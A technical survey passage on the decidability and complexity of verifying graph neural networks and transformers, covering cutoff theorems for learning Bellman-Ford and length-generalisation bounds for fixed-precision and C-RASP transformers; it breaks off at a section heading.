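Most verification questions reduce to whether a network accepts any node of any graph. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that classifies power plants as essential. To check that every plant it classifies as essential has at least three substations, one builds a second network that accepts exactly the plants that the first classifies as essential and that have fewer than three substations. If the second network accepts nothing, the property holds on all graphs.

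The answer depends on how the network represents numbers and which nodes it sums over. The table follows Sälzer's summary of the known results. "Exact" means rational numbers of unlimited precision. "Fixed width" means every number has a fixed number of bits, as in a quantized network. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. NEXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

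| Numbers and activation | Each layer sums over | Graphs | Does the network accept any node? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact, truncated ReLU | neighbours | undirected, finitely many labels | PSPACE-complete |
| exact, truncated ReLU | neighbours or all nodes, in separate layers | undirected, finitely many labels | decidable |
| exact, truncated ReLU | neighbours and all nodes in one layer | undirected, finitely many labels | undecidable |
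| exact, ordinary ReLU | neighbours | undirected, finitely many labels | undecidable |
| exact, either ReLU | neighbours | limited number of neighbours, any rational labels | NEXPTIME-complete |
| fixed width | neighbours | directed | PSPACE-complete |
| fixed width | neighbours and all nodes | directed | NEXPTIME-complete |

Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in 2023 that a question of this kind is undecidable in general but decidable if the number of neighbours is limited. In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024), Benedikt, Lu and Tan say that the undecidable problem covers networks that can always distinguish a node from its neighbours. They translate networks into logical formulas that count neighbours, and separate activation functions with an upper limit from those without one.

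The upper limit matters because it restricts the values a node can pass on. Suppose all labels are 0 or 1 and the weights have the common denominator D. After one layer with truncated ReLU, every number is a multiple of 1/D between 0 and 1, so it has at most D + 1 possible values. An ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so a node can pass on an exact count of any size, much like the counters in the earlier undecidability proofs.

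A network whose layers combine both sums can require one node count to be the product of two others, even with truncated ReLU. Suppose the nodes of an undirected graph are of types A, B and C. The network can require each A-node to have exactly as many C-neighbours as there are B-nodes in the whole graph, and each C-node to have exactly one A-neighbour. A graph with three A-nodes and four B-nodes must then have 3 × 4 = 12 C-nodes. By combining such requirements, a network can accept only graphs whose node counts solve a given equation in whole numbers, and no algorithm can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution.

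This construction needs the nodes at both ends of an edge to count each other, so it fails when nodes receive information only along outgoing edges. For that case, Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that a version with exact integers, truncated ReLU and global readout is decidable. Some networks with ordinary ReLU are also decidable, if raising their inputs never lowers their outputs.

### How large the smallest counterexample can be

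In the undecidable cases, no computable formula can bound the size of the smallest counterexample, for the same reason as with families that simulate a Turing machine. With fixed-width numbers, there are finitely many labelled graphs of each size and the question about all sizes is decidable, so by the earlier equivalence a computable cutoff exists, but it has to be large.

Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, settled the case without global readout. Even there, a small network may accept only very large graphs. Suppose it accepts a node only if that node starts a series of m yes-or-no choices. The node must have one successor for "yes" and one for "no", each of these must have successors for both answers to the next choice, and so on. Every node's label must also repeat the earlier answers. About m layers are enough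 to check this, because each node only has to compare its label with those of its successors. But the last level must contain a different node for each of the 2ᵐ combinations of answers, which is more than a million nodes when m is 20.

For networks with global readout, Chernobrovkin and colleagues group nodes into types. Two nodes have the same type if the network computes the same intermediate numbers at both. For n-bit numbers and a formula of size s, there are at most 2ⁿˢ types, which is about 10⁶⁰ for four-bit numbers and a formula of size 50. In their proof, they look for a possible number of nodes of each type instead of searching through individual graphs.

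The hardness result also rules out a cutoff polynomial in the size of the network. If there were always a counterexample within such a cutoff whenever one existed, a program could guess the graph and run the network on it. The problem would then be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. But the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so it is provably not in NP.

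Sälzer proves that limiting the number of neighbours to three doesn't avoid this if labels can be any rational numbers. The digits of a single fraction can then store the whole tape of a Turing machine. For a run of eight steps, the label of a tree's root stores the machine's state at the start and after step 8. One of the root's children stores the states at the start and after step 4, the other stores those after steps 4 and 8, and so on down to single steps. Each node checks that its first child's end state matches its second child's start state, and passes any error up towards the root. For 2ʰ steps, the tree has 2ʰ⁺¹ − 1 nodes but h levels below the root, so a network with h + 2 layers can check it. A network with 32 layers can therefore check a tree of about two billion nodes.

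Different branches may share nodes, so the smallest accepted graph can be smaller than the tree, but its size still has no polynomial bound. If it had one, a program could guess which linear piece of the ReLU applies at each neuron and then solve linear constraints for the labels, which would again put the problem in NP. For networks of this kind, the smallest counterexample can therefore exceed any polynomial, but not the bound of 3 · 2ᴸ − 2. If the labels come from a fixed finite set, the problem drops to PSPACE, because a program can check the tree one branch at a time. Sälzer, whose paper is a preprint, credits the idea of the proof to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

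The alternative is to look only for counterexamples with a limited number of nodes. Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete and provide a prototype that searches for such counterexamples. They present it as a proof of concept and a baseline for later work, and say its results highlight how hard verification is even with this limit. Any counterexample the search finds shows that the network is wrong, but if it finds none, a larger one may still exist.

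A user also needs to check how the real network adds numbers, because the proof for global readout assumes that adding a number k times gives the same result as multiplying it by k. According to Chernobrovkin and colleagues, this is true of some fixed-point formats but not of floating-point numbers, where rounding can also make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In their tests, networks with eight-bit weights were about as accurate as the originals, but the software kept the results between operations as floating-point numbers, so those networks don't fully match the assumptions of the proof.

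### Eight graphs that settle all the others

Training offers another way to get a guarantee when the network is meant to carry out a known algorithm. The main example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every node. Each node stores the shortest distance found so far, which starts at 0 for the source and at a large number β, meaning "not yet reached", for all others. In each step, a node adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the edge between them, and keeps the smallest result if it is less than its own distance.

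For example, suppose the source has an edge of length 2 to node a and an edge of length 9 to node b, and an edge of length 3 joins a and b. After one step, a has distance 2 and b has distance 9. After two steps, b has distance 5, because the route through a is shorter.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, begin with a network that has only five parameters:

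new x_v = r(w · min r(p·x_u + q·e + b) + c)

Here r is the ordinary ReLU, e is the length of the edge between u and v, and the minimum is taken over v's neighbours and v itself, with e = 0 for v. If wp = 1, wq = 1 and wb + c = 0, the network computes one step of Bellman-Ford, provided that r never sets a value needed for that step to 0.

The training set contains eight paths. Four have a single edge, of length 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the network must compute the distance to the edge's far end. The other four have a first edge of length 10, 12, 14 or 16 and a second edge of length 0. Their middle node already has its distance, which the network must pass on to the last node.

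To see why these paths are enough, consider the four with a single edge. The far end must receive a different number in each. If the minimum comes from that node's own value β, the result doesn't depend on the length of the edge, so it can be correct for at most one of the four. The same is true if the inner r outputs 0, which accounts for at most one more. For at least two lengths, the result is therefore a linear function of the length. Since this function is correct at two lengths, it is correct at every length, so wq = 1 and wb + c = 0. The paths with two edges give wp = 1 in the same way.

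These equations still allow a mistake. With w = p = q = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, the network turns every distance below 1 into 1. The source reveals this, because its distance has to stay 0. (The published proof uses an edge of length 0 at this point, which isn't in the training set, but the source does the same job.)

The theorem also covers small errors. Let ε be any number between 0 and 1. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of the eight paths, then on every graph, where the correct distance is d, the network outputs a number between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε. With ε = 0.1, the training errors must be below 0.005, and the network can output anything from 44.9 to 55.1 for a correct distance of 50.

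This is a cutoff theorem in the sense used throughout. The class is all networks of this form, the property is computing a Bellman-Ford step, and the cutoff is three nodes. The theorem applies regardless of how the five parameters were found.

### Penalising spare parameters

A larger network can be correct on the eight paths and wrong elsewhere. Suppose one more neuron adds r(y − 1000) to the computed distance y. No distance in the training set is above 16, so this neuron has no effect there, but it turns a distance of 1,500 into 2,000.

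For networks of any width and depth, Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = average error + η · (number of parameters that are not zero)

Suppose a network has L layers, each containing feedforward networks of m layers, and must learn K steps of Bellman-Ford, with L at least K. Such a network can implement the algorithm with S = mL + mK + K nonzero parameters. The training set includes a collection of paths with K + 1 edges, two shorter paths and one other small graph. The proof shows that a network with fewer than S nonzero parameters has a large error on at least one of these graphs. The smallest possible loss is therefore η · S.

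A network whose loss is within ε of this minimum, with ε smaller than η, cannot have even one extra parameter. It therefore cannot contain a neuron like the one above, and its remaining parameters must be close to those of Bellman-Ford. The theorem also requires η to be below 1/(2MS), where M is the number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach. Every result, on a graph of any size, is then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct one. For example, if K, L and m are all 2, S is 10 and the relative error is below 5%.

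The theorem has two limits. The total length of all edges must be less than β, so a graph with more edges must have shorter ones. K steps find only routes of up to K edges. For longer routes, the user has to run the network repeatedly, and the guaranteed range widens with each pass. If each pass may be 1% too high, a hundred passes may give a distance 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the correct one.

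In the experiments, the network had two layers with 64 hidden units and learned two steps. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of nonzero parameters, so the researchers penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values. They tested the network on 200 graphs, including complete graphs of up to 200 nodes. The average error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They report that the trained network meets the conditions of the theorem. The table gives the errors on sparse random graphs after one pass and after three.

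| Passes and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pass, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| one pass, penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| three passes, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| three passes, penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

In a single pass, the error hardly changes with the size of the graph, even without the penalty. This is expected, since a node has five neighbours on average whether the graph has a hundred nodes or a thousand. The penalty makes a larger difference when the network runs three times, because errors then build up only without it.

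### Covering all graphs with finitely many

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extend this from one algorithm to a large class. They define a distance between nodes of different graphs, under which nodes with similar surroundings are close. A function is Lipschitz with constant M if its results at two nodes differ by at most M times the distance between them. For suitable networks and any chosen distance r, there is a finite set of examples such that every node of every graph, however large, is within r of at least one example.

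If the network is nearly correct on those examples, it is nearly correct everywhere. The network's result changes by at most M · r between any node and the closest example, and so does the correct result if it has the same constant. With M = 2, r = 0.01 and an error of at most 0.01 on the example, the error at the node is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. To limit the network's constant, the training loss includes a penalty for large weights. The loss must also be very small because it is an average. With a thousand examples, the average error must be at most 0.00001 to guarantee that no single error is above 0.01.

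The argument works for networks that aggregate by mean, maximum or minimum. The exact cutoffs for groups of agents excluded networks that receive the share of agents on guard. The mean is allowed here because a small error is acceptable, and a node with 300 red neighbours out of 1,000 is close to one with 3 out of 10.

The argument doesn't apply to ordinary sums, because no finite set of examples is enough for it. In a complete graph, where all nodes are neighbours, each of the n nodes has n − 1 neighbours. If the number of neighbours is Lipschitz with constant M, nodes from complete graphs of different sizes are at least 1/M apart, and there are infinitely many sizes. Some networks can still be checked on finitely many examples. A network that computes w · (number of neighbours) + b is correct on all graphs if it is correct for nodes with one and two neighbours.

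Wittig and colleagues show that their conditions cover Bellman-Ford and, through it, problems such as the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a given capacity. The capacity may grow without limit, but the number of items has a fixed bound because the network needs one layer for each item. Their PageRank example is less informative because the formula in the main text divides by the node's own degree, where standard PageRank divides by the neighbour's, and with the given starting values every node keeps the value 1.

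For Bellman-Ford, the paper also reduces the training set to K + 1 paths and uses a penalty that gradient descent can minimise directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below 1/2, the network's error for a correct distance d is at most ε(d + 1). This guarantee requires the network to have exactly K layers and pass only one number from the neighbours to each node. The edge lengths in the training set and the weight of the penalty also grow exponentially with K, which may be prohibitive according to the paper, though it outlines ways around this. In experiments with two and three steps, the error was no larger on graphs with 1,024 nodes than on graphs with 64.

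Other algorithms are out of reach whatever the training set. One is computing the cost of a minimum spanning tree, which is the smallest total length of edges that connects all nodes. Consider two graphs with six nodes:

- two triangles with sides of length 1, joined corner to corner by three edges of length 10;
- a hexagon with sides of length 1, with each corner joined to the opposite one by an edge of length 10.

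In both graphs, every node has two edges of length 1 and one of length 10, and all its neighbours look the same as it does. A standard network therefore gives the same result for both. But the shortest set of edges connecting all nodes has total length 14 in the first graph (two sides from each triangle and one long edge) and 5 in the second. A standard network also cannot compute shortest distances if nothing marks the source. Wittig and colleagues show that networks that can mark individual nodes can solve both problems.

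### What the training guarantees require

These theorems require the designer to choose a network that suits the algorithm, and to choose the training graphs. The networks in both papers take a minimum over neighbours, as Bellman-Ford does. The papers list the training graphs for Bellman-Ford, but for the general theorem Wittig and colleagues prove only that a suitable set exists, and finding it may take a great deal of computation.

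Somebody must also know the correct result for each training graph and, for the strongest guarantees, the algorithm itself. A user who has the algorithm could just run it, and Wittig and colleagues say they don't aim to replace existing programs for these problems. Nerem and colleagues suggest using such a network as part of a larger one, which might, for example, need shortest paths to plan a route.

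The training loss must also come close to its minimum, and neither paper proves that gradient descent achieves this. For Nerem and colleagues' theorem, the user can check after training by comparing the loss with its minimum, η · S. The check counts every parameter that is not exactly zero, so the user may have to set tiny parameters to zero and check the resulting network instead.

A network that predicts whether a molecule is toxic meets few of these conditions. Nobody has a short algorithm for toxicity that the designer could build into the network, and the training set consists of the molecules that chemists happen to have tested. High accuracy on small molecules therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on large ones. The user can still try to verify particular requirements, for instance that the network flags every molecule containing a certain group of atoms. Each atom in a molecule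 has only a few neighbours, so without global readout, the cutoff for a requirement about a single atom depends only on the number of neighbours and layers, although it grows exponentially with the number of layers. This cutoff does not cover predictions about the whole molecule, which need a sum or an average over all its atoms.

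## Bounding the input length at which a transformer must be checked

A transformer that succeeds on short inputs may still fail on longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

The counterpart of a cutoff is a length bound. If two models agree on all inputs up to this length, they agree on all inputs. Usually one model is the trained network and the other is a reference network that gives the correct answers. The user doesn't need to have the reference network, but a network of known size that computes those answers must exist.

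Whether a computable length bound exists depends mainly on how the network rounds numbers when it combines information from many positions.

### What attention adds up

Each token starts with a list of numbers. In every layer, several attention heads combine information from earlier positions. At position i, a head compares a list called the query, computed at i, with a list called the key, computed at each earlier position j. The comparison gives a score s_j. The head's output is a weighted average of further lists, the values v_j:

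output at i = (Σ e^(s_j) · v_j) / (Σ e^(s_j)), where both sums run over the earlier positions j

A small feedforward network then processes the result at each position separately.

Suppose a head gives all earlier positions the same score, and the value is 1 for the letter a and −1 for the letter b. After 500 a's and 501 b's, the average is −1/1001. If the network rounds only this average, and always down, the result is still negative, which shows that b is more frequent. This works for inputs of any length, but the sums inside the head need more digits as the input grows.

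A fixed-precision transformer represents every number, including these sums, with a value from one finite set. On a long enough input, the sums can't all be represented, so the head can't compare the two counts.

### Two networks and an automaton that never goes back

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a length bound for fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers. In the paper's model, a sum with more than K copies of the same positive number overflows to infinity, and a head whose denominator is infinite outputs 0. For each kind of earlier position, any count above r = K + 1 therefore has the same effect on the head as a count of r.

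Everything such a network can use from the past then consists of yes-or-no facts, such as "at least three earlier positions had this key and this value". Like the echo thresholds in the consensus algorithms, these facts can change from false to true but never back. There are finitely many of them, so the number of changes is bounded, however long the input is.

The proof builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one letter at a time. Its state records these facts for both networks running on the same input, along with whether their outputs have ever differed. The automaton can stay in a state, but it never returns to one it has left, because a fact that has become true stays true. Its height is the largest number of state changes that any input can cause.

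If the two networks disagree on some input, then every letter of a shortest such input changes the automaton's state. Otherwise, deleting a letter that leaves the state unchanged would not affect the rest of the run, and the networks would also disagree on the shorter input. A shortest such input is therefore no longer than the height, so any upper bound on the height also bounds the input length that must be checked.

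For example, suppose inputs consist of a's and b's. Network A outputs 1 as soon as it has read a block of a's followed by a b. Network B outputs 1 only after another a begins a third block. The table traces both networks on the input aaabba.

| Letter | a | a | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State of the automaton | one block | one block | one block | disagreement | disagreement | disagreement |

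The second and third a's don't change the state, so the input still leads to a disagreement without them. The shortest such input is ab. The automaton has only two other states, the initial one and one for inputs that begin with b, on which both networks output 0 forever. The automaton's height is therefore 2, which is a length bound for this pair.

In general, a network that detects k blocks and one that detects k + 1 first disagree on an alternating word of length k. For k = 6 this word is ababab, so checking all words of up to five letters would find no difference.

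### The two formulas for C

Henry and colleagues bound the height in two ways, and their length bound C is the smaller result:

C₀ = r · (L_s · D_s · p^(d_s + 1) + L_t · D_t · p^(d_t + 1)) + 1

C₁ = (r · L_s + m)! / ((r · L_s)! · m!)

Here p is the size of the finite set of numbers, and m is the number of different tokens. L is the number of layers, D is the number of values the network stores at each position, and d is the number of those values each head handles. The subscript s stands for the trained network (the "student") and t for the reference network (the "teacher"), which cannot have more layers than the student.

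C₀ counts the facts. A key is a list of d numbers, each with p possible values, so there are p^d possible keys. For each key, the proof records which of the p numbers occurs in each of the d places of the value. This gives d · p^(d + 1) kinds of earlier position for each head, with up to r thresholds for each kind. Multiplying by the number of heads turns the leading factor d into D. Each fact changes at most once, and the final 1 is for the disagreement.

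C₁ depends on how deeply facts about the past can be nested, as in "there was an earlier a, and before it a b", and not on the width of the networks. Each layer adds at most r levels of nesting. With two letters and two levels, the only relevant facts are which letters have occurred and which letters came before them. In the word aabab, every letter adds something new: the first a, an a after an a, a b after only a's, an a after both letters, and a b after both letters. Further letters can't add anything new. The formula for two letters and two levels gives 6, one for each of these five changes and one for the disagreement.

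Suppose two toy networks can use only the numbers −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞, so p is 5. Adding two 1's overflows, so K is 1 and r is 2. Both networks have two layers and two heads of width 1, so D is 2 and C₀ = 2 · (100 + 100) + 1 = 401. With a two-letter alphabet, C₁ = 6! / (4! · 2!) = 15, so if the networks agree on all 65,534 words of 1 to 15 letters, they agree on every word. With a ten-letter alphabet, C₁ is 1,001, so C is the smaller bound, 401, and there are far too many words of that length to check.

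For a more realistic size, suppose both networks have 12 layers, each with 12 heads of width 64, and use 8-bit numbers, so p is 256. The appendix defines r as K + 1 but gives no value of K for 8-bit numbers. If the numbers are evenly spaced, the largest is about 127 times the smallest positive one, so 128 is a reasonable assumption for r. C₀ is then about 8 × 10¹⁶², and C₁ depends on the number of tokens.

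| Different tokens | C₁ | C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,181,953 | 1,181,953 |
| 4, as in DNA | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 256, as in single bytes | 4 × 10³¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁶² |
| 50,000, as in a language model | a number with about 3,000 digits | 8 × 10¹⁶² |

Even in the first row, there are more than 10³⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰ words, too many to check. Henry and colleagues say their main limitation is that the results predict growth rates but not yet realistic numbers. They leave open whether strong quantization, which stores each number in very few bits, would help. By their formula, it doesn't help enough on its own, since C₀ for the same two networks is still about 3 × 10⁸³ with 4-bit numbers and r = 8.

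Part of the bound's size is unavoidable. Henry and colleagues construct two two-layer networks that read only the letter a. In both, a head averages the value 1 over all earlier positions, so it outputs 1 until more than K positions precede the current one and the sum overflows. The first network outputs the head's value, while the second keeps outputting 1 once the head has output 1. If K is 127, the networks agree on inputs of up to 128 letters and disagree at the 129th letter.

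In a similar construction with a fixed set of numbers, a network with 2m layers outputs 1 only at position m, so on every shorter input it agrees with a network that always outputs 0. Any length bound must therefore grow at least in proportion to both the size of the number set and the number of layers. The paper doesn't show that the bound must grow exponentially with the width of the heads, so there may be much smaller bounds.

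### Training on longer words instead of more words

Since nobody can train on every word up to length C, Henry and colleagues also study random samples. They consider an idealised learner called Guess & Check, which draws parameter settings at random until one gives the correct output on all the training words. Suppose there are N training words, drawn at random from all words of up to n letters. Then, with high probability, the share of random words of up to any greater length on which the student is wrong is at most

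(m / (m − 1)) · B / (N · a(n))

B grows with the sizes of the two networks. The term a(n) is the probability of getting at least C heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/m. The coin models the automaton's progress, since at least one of the m letters moves it on until it reaches a state it can never leave. A word too short to bring the automaton to such a state may contain no information about how the networks differ on long inputs.

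For the toy network with two letters, C is 15. With training words of up to 15 letters, a(15) is 1/32,768, and with up to 30 letters, a(30) is 0.57. Doubling the maximum length therefore reduces the number of words required by a factor of about 19,000. Further increases have little effect because a(n) can't exceed 1. A related lemma shows that if the error is at most 1% on random words of up to 65 letters, it is below 3% for every greater maximum length.

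B contains the product of the two networks' widths for Guess & Check, whereas the corresponding term contains the square of the student's width for a learner that may choose any setting that fits the data. The theory therefore predicts that a large network can learn a simple task from fairly few examples.

The researchers tested these predictions on three families of tasks.

| Family | What the network must determine | Values of k |
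|---|---|---|
| alternating blocks | whether k alternating blocks of a's and b's have occurred | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| alphabet | whether all k letters have occurred | 10, 12, 15, 20 |
| induction head | which of k letters have already followed the current one | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The experiments used ordinary 32-bit transformers trained with Adam, a standard gradient method, with ten random seeds for each setting. The results include only runs with perfect accuracy on the training words. To measure the trade-off between the length and number of training words, the networks were tested on words five times as long. Larger values of k required longer training words and more of them. In all three families, longer training words could replace a much larger number of short ones. Network size made little difference, even less than the Guess & Check bound predicts.

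These results support the predicted shape of the trade-off, but they don't test the length bound. For 32-bit numbers, C is so large that no training word came close to it. The theorem also concerns exact outputs, while the experiments compared only their signs, because exact equality is unrealistic for 32-bit numbers. Something other than the theorem must therefore explain the good results at five times the training length, and those results don't show what happens at a hundred times that length.

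### How counting encodes multiplication

The bound C exists because fixed-precision attention can count only up to r. Yang and colleagues prove that no computable length bound exists for transformers that don't round inside attention, even if they have only two layers.

Their proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs recognise exactly the same sets of inputs as these transformers. A C-RASP program applies tests at each position. A test may check the current letter or combine other tests with "and", "or" and "not". It may also count the positions so far where another test holds, and compare sums and differences of such counts with a constant. The program accepts a word if its final test holds at the last position. Its depth is the number of counts nested inside one another.

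For example, a program can check that parentheses match and are never nested more than four levels deep. The number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones must be between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end. To check every position, the program counts the positions where the condition fails and requires that count to be 0. The test at each position also uses counts, so the program has depth 2.

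Like the undecidability proof for graph networks with global readout, this one relies on Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such an equation has a solution. Any such equation can be split into steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Yang and colleagues represent a solution as a word in which each letter stands for a variable and occurs as many times as that variable's value.

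The first two forms are easy. For x + y = z, the program checks that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. For multiplication, the word needs extra letters, written here as capitals. The word for 3 · 2 = 6 is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

It has three x's, two y's and six z's. Each y follows a block of z's that should be as long as the block of x's. C-RASP counts always begin at the start of the word, so the program can't count the second block's z's separately. The Z's solve this by cancelling the z's of earlier blocks.

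| Position | x's so far | z's so far | Z's so far | z's minus Z's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first y | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| first Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| second y | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| second Y | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The program checks these conditions, each of which compares only counts:

- all x's come first;
- y and Y alternate, beginning with y and ending with Y;
- a z occurs only when there are as many y's as Y's, and a Z only when there is one more y;
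- at each y, the z's minus the Z's equal the x's;
- at each Y and at the end of the word, there are as many z's as Z's.

Any word that meets them has one block of z's for each y, and each block is as long as the block of x's. The number of z's is therefore the product. (The printed formulas leave out the condition at the end of the word, without which xxxz would encode 3 · 0 = 1, but adding it repairs the proof.)

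To combine several steps, the word contains one segment for each. Take the equation x · (x + 1) = 6, which splits into x · y = z, z = 6, u = 1 and x + u = y. With slashes between the segments, the word for the solution x = 2 is

xx zz y ZZ Y zz y ZZ Y zz y ZZ Y / zzzzzz / u / xx u yyy

The program finds the segment a letter belongs to by counting the slashes before it. It also checks that each variable has the same count in every segment that uses it. If we replace 6 with 7, the program accepts no word, because no whole number x satisfies x · (x + 1) = 7.

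Some of these tests nest counts more than two deep. Yang and colleagues show how to reduce any program to depth two by adding marks to the letters. Each mark records whether an inner test holds at that position, and the new program requires the number of wrong marks to be 0. The new program accepts at least one word exactly when the original does.

An algorithm that could tell whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one word could therefore tell whether any Diophantine equation has a solution, so no such algorithm exists. A computable length bound would provide one. A program that accepts no word agrees on every input with a program that always rejects, and the bound would leave only finitely many words on which to compare the two, just as a computable cutoff leaves only finitely many sizes to check. So no computable bound exists for C-RASP or for the equivalent transformers.

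A short program can also reject all words up to a very large length without rejecting every word. The smallest whole-number solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation accepts a word only if some letter occurs x² times in it, so the shortest word it accepts has more than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters.

### Counting only up to a threshold

Yang and colleagues recover a computable bound by allowing counts to be added but not subtracted. The resulting positive fragment, C-RASP₊, can still test whether the number of a's plus twice the number of b's is at least 5, but not whether there are at least as many a's as b's. It recognises the same sets of inputs as fixed-precision transformers.

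If a C-RASP₊ program accepts any word, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the program. The proof first breaks each sum into separate thresholds. For example, "there are at least three a's and b's in total" becomes "there are at least three a's, or at least two a's and one b, or at least one a and two b's, or at least three b's". It then replaces each threshold with nested statements about earlier positions, so "there are at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with another a before it, and another before that". Kousha Etessami, Moshe Vardi and Thomas Wilke proved in 2002 that such formulas have a small-model property: if any word satisfies the formula, so does one whose length is polynomial in the formula's size. The rewriting can make the program exponentially longer, so the final bound is exponential.

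A length bound for two programs comes from applying this result to a third program that accepts a word when exactly one of the first two accepts it.

A one-line program shows that the exponential bound is optimal:

number of a's = n

If a is the only letter, the program accepts only one word, which has n letters. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so for n = 1,000,000,000 the program contains a 30-digit binary number, while the shortest word it accepts has a billion letters. Likewise, a one-layer fixed-precision transformer with p-bit numbers can recognise inputs with at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16-bit numbers, such a transformer rejects every input of up to 65,535 letters.

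Computers round inside attention, so the uncomputability theorem doesn't strictly apply to a network running on real hardware. But rounding may affect counts only on very long inputs. When ones are added one at a time in 32-bit floating point, the sum stops growing at 16,777,216. On shorter inputs, a network can compare counts much as a C-RASP program does. Henry and colleagues also cite evidence that trained transformers keep working at greater lengths on some tasks that no fixed-precision transformer can perform, such as finding which of two letters is more frequent. For such a task, the reference network that C requires doesn't exist.

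### Bounds under other assumptions

Several earlier results assume different models, which is why they appear to conflict with these. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li proved computable bounds for C-RASP programs of depth one and some of depth two. Yang and colleagues explain that the depth-two programs may use only two letters, and that their tests may not contain added constants such as the 4 in the parentheses example. They also prove that no such program can recognise matching parentheses of limited depth, so the computable bound covers a strictly smaller class.

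Other papers concern whether a transformer accepts any input at all. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange (2025), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved this undecidable for a model in which each head averages equally over the positions with the highest score. According to Yang and colleagues, this model is less restricted than C-RASP, so the result for C-RASP is stronger. Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin (2026), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, studied heads that select a single position and showed that the question is then EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a program can solve with memory exponential in the size of its input. The length of the shortest accepted input therefore has a computable bound, but that bound is probably more than exponential, for the same kind of reason that the bounds for graph networks had to exceed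 any polynomial.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, require only approximate agreement. They look for a length n such that, if the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε on all inputs of up to n tokens, the outputs differ by at most a constant times ε on all inputs. In their proofs, they replace a long input with a short one on which each network gives nearly the same output as it did on the long one.

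For networks with one layer and finite precision, the short input has nearly the same proportions of tokens as the long one. As with graph networks that take a mean over neighbours, small changes in these proportions are acceptable because the guarantee allows small errors. The bound grows in proportion to the larger of two terms:

2^(p/γ) and W² · Δ⁷ · m⁶ · τ² / ε²

Here p is the number of bits and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. W measures the size of the weights, m is the number of different tokens, and Δ and τ describe the positional information. In this model, score differences grow with input length, so from length 2^(p/γ) on, rounding removes all but the highest-scoring positions. With eight bits, this length is 65,536 for a gap of 0.5 and about 10²⁴ for a gap of 0.1. In the second term, halving ε multiplies the length by 4, and doubling the number of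 tokens multiplies it by 64. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so it describes how the required length grows but doesn't give a length to test.

For a two-layer transformer with unlimited precision, the short input consists of randomly chosen stretches of the long one. The stretches are long enough to preserve most groups of neighbouring tokens. The bound on input length is a power of 1/ε, with an exponent of at least 3, and it grows exponentially with the weights of the first layer.

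This seems to contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, whose networks also have two layers. They suggest the difference lies in the functions applied at each position. Izzo and colleagues allow only functions whose output changes gradually with the input. Checking that two counts are exactly equal seems to require a function whose output jumps suddenly, and every known translation from C-RASP to transformers uses one.

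| Model | Type of agreement | Length bound |
|---|---|---|
| fixed precision, any depth | exact | computable, at most exponential |
| no rounding inside attention, two or more layers | exact | none computable |
| C-RASP, depth one | exact | quadratic in the largest constant |
| C-RASP, depth two without added constants | exact | exponential in the number of inner tests |
| one layer, finite precision | within ε | as in the two terms above |
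| two layers, unlimited precision, gradual functions | within ε | a power of 1/ε |

Izzo and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial tasks. In one, the network had to predict the next token from what had followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens. As the test inputs got longer, the error levelled off. Longer training inputs lowered this level, and larger vocabularies raised it. These results match the theory, although the experiments don't test the exponents.

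### Positional information and gradient training

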